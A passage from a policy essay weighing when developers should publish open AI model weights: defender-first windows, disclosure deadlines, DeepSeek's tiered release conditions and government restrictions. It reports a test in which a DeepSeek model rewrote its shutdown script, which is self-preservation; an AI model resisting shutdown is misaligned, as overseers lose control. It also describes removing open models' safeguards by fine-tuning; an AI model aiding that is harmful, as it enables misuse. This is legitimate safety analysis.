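| Commey's baseline | 2.5 | 9% | 60% | 70% |
| Two weeks on average | 26 | 62% | 96% | 96% |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. That window is as short as the one in the first column. On these figures, it is long enough for a company that fixes its own code quickly but almost useless to an overworked volunteer.

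The formula treats deployment as a single event, so it suits one organisation better than a whole country's hospitals, only some of which will finish deployment. It also leaves out the chance that one of the chosen defenders leaks the model.

Software companies have long used similar windows for individual flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details after a deadline, traditionally 90 days. Anthropic will cut its deadline to 30 days for serious flaws reported from January 2027 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). One reason is that AI can now help write fixes, which raises μ in the formula. The other is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another, so a secret no longer lasts for months. This raises λ. Commey proves that if a head start is the only benefit of a window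 and every day of delay does some harm, the best window shrinks towards zero as λ rises.

### Four policies compared

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version of the model. The laboratory can keep control through hosted access, give selected defenders early access before publishing the weights with safeguards, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with very few safeguards.

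Sophisticated attackers can strip the safeguards from published weights, but under the model's assumptions, the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders only 13% less effective. Safeguards may therefore be worth having even if sophisticated attackers can remove them.

Commey calculated each policy's welfare at the baseline, then tried 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs and recorded which policy had the highest welfare in each. The last column shows the results of the same test with wider ranges for every input.

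| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Comes first, standard ranges | Comes first, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights | −1.07 | 31% | 24% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | 33% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% | 32% |
| Open weights with few safeguards | −1.96 | 7% | 11% |

Each percentage is the share of the combinations Commey chose to try in which a policy comes first, not the probability that the policy is right. The percentages change a good deal with that choice. Controlled access comes first in only 8% of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32% when they are wide. The best window at the baseline lasts 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, and Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

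In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the attackers' speed affects the results less than the amount of opportunistic misuse or the assumed benefits of openness. Controlled access comes first in 25% of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' speed and 13% in the fastest. That share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38% in the highest. It falls from 31.5% when the assumed benefits of openness are small to 6.5% when they are large.

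Those assumed benefits also decide the baseline ranking. They add 0.74 to the welfare of open weights with safeguards, relative to controlled access, but that policy's total lead is only 0.35, so controlled access would rank first if openness brought no benefits beyond security. The model will therefore tend to favor release if its user already thinks the other benefits of openness are large, and control if the user doubts them.

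Commey also allowed for the time each side needs to put published weights to use. Releasing weights to everyone on the same day beats a defender-first window only if defenders start using them effectively before sophisticated attackers do. Defenders without suitable computers or staff may not manage that.

### A contest over software flaws

A second model, also from July 2026, supports defender-first windows more strongly. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe a laboratory that decides when to release a new AI model. An attacker and a defender then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The laboratory can release the AI model to both sides at once, give it to the defender first, or withhold it from both.

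The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it, a figure based on how long software companies typically need to fix known flaws. The attacker can either find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, or work out an exploit from the shipped patch. Each week of attack does damage in proportion to the number of machines still unpatched. The researchers work backwards from the last week to find each side's best moves, then choose the laboratory's window by weighing the defender's losses against a penalty for each week of delay.

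Nobody has measured how often an AI model completes each step in a week, so the researchers had GPT-5.1 estimate the chances from benchmark results while playing five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. This simulated panel estimated that a week's attempt at writing an exploit had a 14% chance of success with Claude Opus 4.6 and a 26% chance with Mythos Preview. For writing a patch, the estimate rose only from 24% to 31%.

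The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance, so the panel's estimates imply these times for a single flaw:

| Who has which model | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

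Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it helps the attacker more. The defender ships first only with a head start. In the full contest, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changes the defender's losses. If the defender gets Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, the frequency stays at 0.27 and the defender loses about a quarter less.

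Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps. The panel's estimates suggest that this is only part of the reason. When both sides use GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 35 weeks for the defender to ship a patch and 39 for the attacker to finish. In these estimates, the attacker moves ahead with later models because the panel thinks those models have improved most at writing exploits. If the panel is wrong about that, the case for a head start is weaker.

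For each of four successive model upgrades, the researchers drew estimates at random from the range over which the panel disagreed. A defender-first window was best in 80% to 95% of draws. Those percentages may overstate how robust the result is, because all five experts were the same language model with different instructions and probably disagreed less than real experts would. The length of the window is also much less certain than the choice to have one. For Mythos Preview, the best length was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 with two.

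*The Oracle's Gambit* differs most from Commey's model in assuming that the attacker can't find a substitute during the window. At Commey's baseline rate, there is only a 65% chance that sophisticated attackers would still lack one after 24 weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*), and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about 20 weeks later, so the real window was shorter than 24 weeks. *The Oracle's Gambit* also leaves out the other benefits of openness and does not distinguish published weights from a hosted service that screens requests. It therefore supports giving defenders the model first, but provides little basis for deciding whether the developer should publish the weights afterwards.

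### Which inputs anyone can measure

The best available guide to the attackers' rate is how far open models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model's hacking ability to that of a closed model from four months earlier. If attackers waited five and a half months on average, their rate would be about 2.2 a year, more than twice Commey's baseline. With μ = 2, a half-year window would succeed 42% of the time instead of 52%.

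Commey warns against treating the lag as an attacker's waiting time. A state may steal a model long before anyone publishes one, and a criminal may need months to put a published model to use. An open release also reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, whereas the analysis treats their waits as independent.

| Input | Evidence so far | Could anyone measure it before a release? |
|---|---|---|
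| Sophisticated attackers' wait for a substitute | Lag of open models | Only roughly, because theft is secret |
| Defenders' wait for a substitute they can afford and lawfully use | Lag of open models, hardware prices | Yes, by asking them |
| Time from access to installed protection | Patch records | Yes, if developers keep full records |
| Number of opportunistic attackers and the harm they do | Reports after attacks | Mostly a guess |
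| Extra protection when many people take part | Individual cases | Mostly a guess |
| How often safeguards block defenders | The refusals Hugging Face met in July | Yes, if providers count them |
| One-time cost of losing recall | None | No, it is a judgement about rare disasters |

Some indirect measures help. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 in fees with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4 Pro. An opportunistic attacker therefore needs very little money, but these estimates don't measure how many people would try. Emberson (2026) found in *Disclosed CVEs* that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. That count is a good indicator of how much defenders are finding, though not of how many machines have the fixes.

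Opportunistic misuse and the wider benefits of openness, the two inputs that did most to change Commey's ranking, are among the hardest to measure. The evidence for both models also comes from hacking. For biological weapons, μ would be far lower, because physical defences take much longer to build than software patches.

### What a head start adds to the example

In the base example, publishing now is worth 10, and waiting a year for perfect test results is worth 16. Suppose the developer instead gives selected defenders the model for a fixed time and then publishes, whatever any test shows. If the model is dangerous and the defenders finish first, they prevent half of the loss of 100. Each year of delay costs 10 in lost benefits, as before. The plan is then worth:

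10 − 10w + 10 × chance of success

Lengthening the window is worthwhile until the extra chance of success no longer pays for the delay. With the attackers' rate at 0.95, the best windows are:

| Defenders' speed (μ) | Best window | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | None | 10.0 |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 11.0 |
| 2.5 | 14 weeks | 11.7 |
| 26 | 6 weeks | 18.1 |

A six-week delay is better than a year of perfect testing if defenders are very fast, but pointless if they are slow. The benefit of giving defenders time doesn't depend on the developer learning anything, unlike the option value of waiting for test results, so a short delay can be justified even when no test could reveal the danger.

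The developer can also combine the two by letting defenders use the model during the year of testing. With μ = 2, defenders then have a 64% chance of finishing first, which reduces the average loss caused by a dangerous model to 68. Waiting is then the better choice as long as the chance that a rival publishes an equal model after the year is below 62.5%, compared with 37.5% without defenders' help.

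## Setting the terms of a release

Several risks together can cancel the advantage of waiting. In the base example, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting a year for perfect test results is worth 16. Suppose a developer that waits faces a 15% chance of never publishing a model that proves safe, a 10% chance that its weights leak publicly, and a 15% chance that a rival publishes an equally capable model after the first year. With any one or two of these risks, waiting is still better than publishing now. With all three, it is very slightly worse.

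| What can go wrong | Value of waiting |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| Safe model never opened (15%) | 13.6 |
| Leak (10%) | 14.0 |
| Rival release (15%) | 13.6 |
| Never opened, and leak | 11.6 |
| Never opened, and rival release | 11.6 |
| Leak, and rival release | 11.9 |
| All three | 9.9 |

The last figure comes from working out the safe and dangerous cases separately. If the model is safe, society misses the later benefits of 20 only when the developer never publishes and no rival does either. The chance of that is 0.15 × 0.85, or about 13%, so the benefits average 17.45. If the model is dangerous, there is a 15% chance of a rival's release, which costs a net 80. There is also an 8.5% chance (0.10 × 0.85) of a leak without a rival's release, which costs 100. The average loss is 20.5. Waiting is then worth:

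0.8 × 17.45 − 0.2 × 20.5 = 13.96 − 4.10 = 9.86

This calculation treats the three risks as independent, but they probably aren't. Meta and OpenAI both returned to open weights when rivals were publishing, so a developer may be most likely to stay closed when nobody else has released a comparable open model. If it stayed closed only in those cases, waiting would be worth 9.5. If leaks happened only when a rival was going to publish anyway, waiting would be worth 11.6.

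Every input is a guess, so a difference of 0.14 means very little. Modest changes in how a developer handles the release have much larger effects. Cutting the chance of never opening a safe model from 15% to 5% raises the value of waiting to 11.2, and halving the chance of a leak raises it to 10.7. Shortening the wait helps even more, as long as the tests still work.

### Testing the model as an attacker would have it

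People who download a model don't get the hosted version's safeguards, so a developer should test the model without them before deciding whether to publish its weights. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did so 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

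Besides removing the filters, attackers can train the model further. OpenAI tried to allow for this before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects, biology and hacking, a method they called malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. For biology, they trained the model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks related to creating a threat, and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text.

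They then compared the result with open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below its "High" danger level in both subjects. The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3. It might have added slightly to what open models could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI counted these findings in favour of publishing.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores support the view that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. They are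 less reassuring about the total danger, because every model in the comparison was close to expert level.

OpenAI's method is worth copying, but "worst case" overstates what it can establish. It covered two subjects and used the training methods OpenAI had in 2025. Attackers can use later methods, or answers from stronger models, as the chemistry study of older open-weight models found. The comparison with o3 also depends on whether OpenAI judged o3 correctly. And a model's score doesn't measure how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Researchers have to measure that with an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others without it.

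A test is also hard to interpret unless the tester specifies which attacker it imitates. Zhang proposes describing the attacker before the test begins, much as medical researchers register a trial's methods in advance. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. For example, the attack on EleutherAI's filtered models represented someone skilled at training models, with a suitable data set and about $100. It provided good evidence of how the models would withstand such a person, but little evidence of how they would withstand a laboratory with a budget of millions.

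Some experts doubt that tests can ever justify a release. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It expected such assurances to become harder to give.

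Krueger is right that a clean result doesn't prove safety, but a test can still be worth running. Its value depends on how often it would catch a dangerous model and how long it takes. The next table keeps the three risks from the combined example and changes only the length of testing. It assumes that the test never flags a safe model and that a safe model is released as soon as testing ends.

| Length of testing | Value if the test is perfect | Share of dangerous models it must catch to match publishing now |
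|---|---|---|
| One month | 16.1 | 29% |
| Three months | 15.0 | 44% |
| Six months | 13.3 | 65% |
| One year | 9.9 | Even a perfect test falls just short |

A month of hard testing is therefore worth doing even if it misses most dangerous models. A developer that wants to wait a year needs a better reason than thoroughness, such as a danger that appears only after long use, or defenders who need that time to prepare.

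Testing before release works best when the danger shows up quickly in the laboratory and the developer is willing to act on what it finds. Testing has failed if outsiders get more out of the model after publication than the testers did. To check this, the developer can publish its estimate of the model's worst-case score with the weights, then compare it with the best results anyone achieves over the following year. If outsiders soon beat the estimate, the testing was too weak and the developer should leave a wider margin for its next model.

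### DeepSeek's conditions for publication

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 is the most detailed statement so far by a leading open-weight developer of when it would not publish a model's weights. The 12-page summary begins by restating DeepSeek's commitment to open weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek assesses hosting and publication separately, so a model may qualify for the hosted service but not for download.

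The company tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest model that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. It doesn't use an overall ranking, because a model that is mediocre in general might still be the best available at one dangerous task.

| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
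|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but weaker than the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, protective measures, consideration of a staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, committee approval |

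Every model meant for publication must also be tested without the hosted service's safeguards. At L2, DeepSeek prioritizes protections that still work after release, according to the technology site Zhidx (智东西). Removing dangerous material from the training data would qualify, but a filter that stays on the company's own servers would not. Alibaba and Tencent have recently announced that they will reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, Guancha (观察者网) reported.

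In a red-line analysis, a company judges how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome it considers unacceptable. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which defines them by where the model will run, who might misuse it and what it would let them do. The company records each harm's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty of the estimate, and how much risk the release adds, both on its own and cumulatively. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, release a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

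Outsiders would find it hard to check most of this. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits, and it has not committed to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin. The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from the company's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek requires the people who assess safety to be independent of those who manage releases, and it promises to give its reasons for publishing in each model's documentation. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, questions whether companies will keep such voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

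DeepSeek removed the document from its website within a day, so it is unclear whether the policy is in force. Users had already saved copies, and other developers can still learn from the design. The Chinese government may in any case take over part of the decision if it adopts the tiered system that Cheung and Wang described.

### Whether a rule based on rivals limits the risk

Comparing a model with its rivals is a practical way to estimate marginal risk, and DeepSeek's levels demand the most care when a release would add the most. But the rivals keep improving. Suppose DeepSeek has a model that scores 80 on some scale of hacking ability and keeps it unpublished while others release theirs:

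| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | Level of the model that scores 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 75 | L3 |
| June, after a new closed model | 60 | 90 | L2 |
| September, after a rival's open release | 85 | 95 | L1 |

The model's capabilities did not change between January and September, but the conditions for publishing it went from the strictest to the mildest. Whether that change makes sense depends on which rival's action prompted it.

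The step from L2 to L1 is mostly reasonable. Attackers can already download a better model, so withholding the weaker one protects few people. Cost is the main exception. Kimi K3 needs a very expensive machine even after heavy compression. A slightly weaker model that ran on a laptop would count as L1, yet it would give far more people nearly the same ability. DeepSeek's comparison would work better if it were based on what attackers could do for a given amount of money.

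The step from L3 to L2 is harder to defend. If a better closed model's safeguards hold, it may give criminals nothing new, yet still relax the rule for an open model that would help them considerably. A sounder comparison would use closed models with their safeguards switched on.

The red lines are meant to stop this drift, because they refer to outcomes rather than rivals. They apply at L2 and L3 but not at L1, so if one careless developer published a model beyond a red line, every other developer with the same policy could publish slightly weaker ones without a red-line analysis. Several careful developers could also collectively raise the baseline in small steps, each of which passes its own L2 review. DeepSeek's record of cumulative risk could reveal this, but it would help only if the committee were willing to refuse a model that adds little risk by itself.

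A rule of this kind allows more risk as the overall level of risk rises, unless part of the rule stays fixed. The fixed part could be a red line that applies at every level, or a comparison with the best open model on a set date. A regulator or an outside researcher could tell that the rule was failing if models kept passing at L2 with abilities that would have put them at L3 a year earlier, and nobody could point to an improvement in defences that justified the change. A committee that never refused anything would be another warning sign, though it might have had little to refuse because the developer dropped its dangerous models early.

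### Delays with a date attached

When a developer launches a hosted model, it can make later publication of the weights more likely by promising a date, such as six months after launch. Businesses could then plan for the open version before committing to a closed supplier. People would also notice if the developer missed the date, as xAI did with Grok 3.

An unconditional date, however, loses the main benefit of waiting. In the base example, a developer that waits a year and then publishes regardless of the test results gets 0, compared with 10 for publishing at once. The promise therefore needs an exception, written by the developer in advance, that names the tests and the results that would stop publication. If the tests don't produce those results, the developer publishes the weights on the promised date. The developer must then produce evidence to justify withholding, whereas an open-ended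 delay lets it withhold by doing nothing.

The exception has to be narrow, because one like "unless we identify safety concerns" would excuse almost any delay. A developer could instead write "unless the fine-tuned model completes this simulated attack in more than three of 20 attempts." It would also need a way to deal with dangers it hadn't thought of, such as letting an outside body grant one extension of fixed length, with published reasons. Zhang describes the safety policies of the leading companies as similar "if-then" commitments, in which a test result triggers a particular safeguard, and notes that hardly anyone has seen how they work under pressure. Most such policies specify when a company must add restrictions, but a dated release also needs a commitment about when the company will lift them.

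To make the promise more credible, a developer could deposit the weights with a trusted organisation that would publish them if the conditions were met, but this would create another copy that could leak. Using the combined example's figures, the deposit would do more harm than good if it made publication of a safe model ten percentage points more likely but a leak more than eight points more likely. A contract with customers that included a penalty for missing the date would avoid the extra copy.

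A company could also release each model's weights once it has a better model to sell, instead of on a fixed date. Meta did roughly this with Muse Spark. The company is more likely to keep to this arrangement because it suits its interests, and defenders can use the stronger model by the time attackers get the older one. The company might wait longer to release weights as its profits grow, but publishing how long it waited for each of its last few models would expose this fairly quickly.

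### Stages and early access

Releasing a model in stages lets a developer learn something before each irreversible step. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A developer today might start with hosted access, then offer a hosted fine-tuning service to approved researchers, then publish the weights of a smaller model, and finally those of the full model. Only the last two steps are permanent. If the developer distilled the smaller model from the larger one, publishing it also releases some of the larger one's abilities, so the smaller model needs its own tests.

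Each stage of a release needs a question to answer and a possible result that would stop the next stage. Hosted access can show what ordinary users ask for and which refusals get in their way. A fine-tuning service can show how easily customers add dangerous abilities. Publishing the smaller model shows how quickly outsiders remove its protections. If the developer would move on after a month whatever happened, the stages only delay the release. A developer that can't name any decision that an earlier stage changed should probably drop that stage next time.

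Giving defenders early access to a model can help even when nobody learns anything about it, as long as they finish repairing their systems before attackers find a substitute for the model.

- Defenders should use the model on the developer's machines. Mistral's leaked model came from a customer that held a copy.
- The developer should measure installed fixes. A count of discovered flaws can rise for months without making anyone safer.
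- New defenders need a quick way in, which Hugging Face lacked during the July break-in.

The window works best for a company such as Mozilla, which has its own staff and can update its users' software automatically. A growing backlog of reports, like the one Project Glasswing left with open-source maintainers, would show that the window was failing. Extending the window would then mostly add to the backlog. Paying people to check reports and write patches would help more, and a developer could include this in the release plan and commit the money before the window opens.

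Early access also needs an end date. Without one, the developer decides indefinitely who counts as a defender, and early access becomes ordinary withholding. If early access ends in publication, the developer should tell defenders the date well in advance, so that a hospital, for example, doesn't learn of the release at the same time as a ransomware gang.

### Allowing release now and restricting it later

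A government can leave developers free to publish weights while it watches for evidence of serious harm. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, recommended this in July 2024. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that point or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect evidence on risks and benefits, judge it against agreed indicators, and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to certain models.

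The recommendation made sense for the models of 2024. None of them could build complete attacks on its own, and a restriction was certain to have drawbacks, while nobody had demonstrated the harms it was meant to prevent. Monitoring is cheap and useful under any policy, and it has continued. CAISI now tests leading open models soon after they appear.

Governments are poorly prepared to act on the evidence. Zhang points out that the NTIA and UK AISI both recognise restricting publication as one of the strongest safeguards, but that governments have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it. The NTIA wrote its report because of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A government's promise to restrict later can lapse when the government changes, just as a developer's promise to publish later depends on its future managers. In September 2026,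 GLM-5.3 was building complete attacks on software. A written trigger for that ability would have required a government to decide how to respond instead of only continuing to monitor.

Scott Alexander's August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten predicts that small attacks will come before catastrophic ones. That is a reason to wait even longer before imposing a ban, until the first serious incident. Waiting would spare society the losses from banning models that turn out to be harmless. A later ban would also have much broader support, because people would be responding to something that had happened.

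The main objection is that a ban leaves existing copies in place. How much this matters depends on which models would do the damage. Suppose the open models already in circulation cause 20 units of harm a year, and the next generation would raise that to 50. A ban introduced after the first incident would prevent 30 units a year, but the other 20 would continue until defences improved. If the models in circulation could already cause the full 50, the ban would prevent none of it. Waiting for an incident before banning releases therefore works only if the first incident involves a model much weaker than the one that could cause a disaster.

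Fraud and much of hacking fit the favourable case fairly well, because attacks are frequent, victims usually notice them eventually, and the damage tends to grow over a series of models. Engineered pandemics fit it badly, because attempts are so rare that the first successful one might be the disaster.

The government also has to act quickly once the warning comes. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If a legislature took a year after the first incident to pass a ban, open models could by then handle tasks about eight times as long. Even a six-month delay would allow nearly a threefold increase. Developers would also have a reason to publish before the ban took effect. A government that intends to wait could shorten the delay by passing the law in advance, with the power to restrict new releases taking effect only when a named body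 finds that a condition has been met.

That condition could be a test result rather than an attack. For example, an uplift trial might show that beginners with an open model can complete most of the steps towards a dangerous virus, using harmless substitutes. A government that acted on such a result would sometimes restrict models that nobody would have misused, but it could act before anyone was harmed and before anyone published a stronger model that couldn't be recalled.
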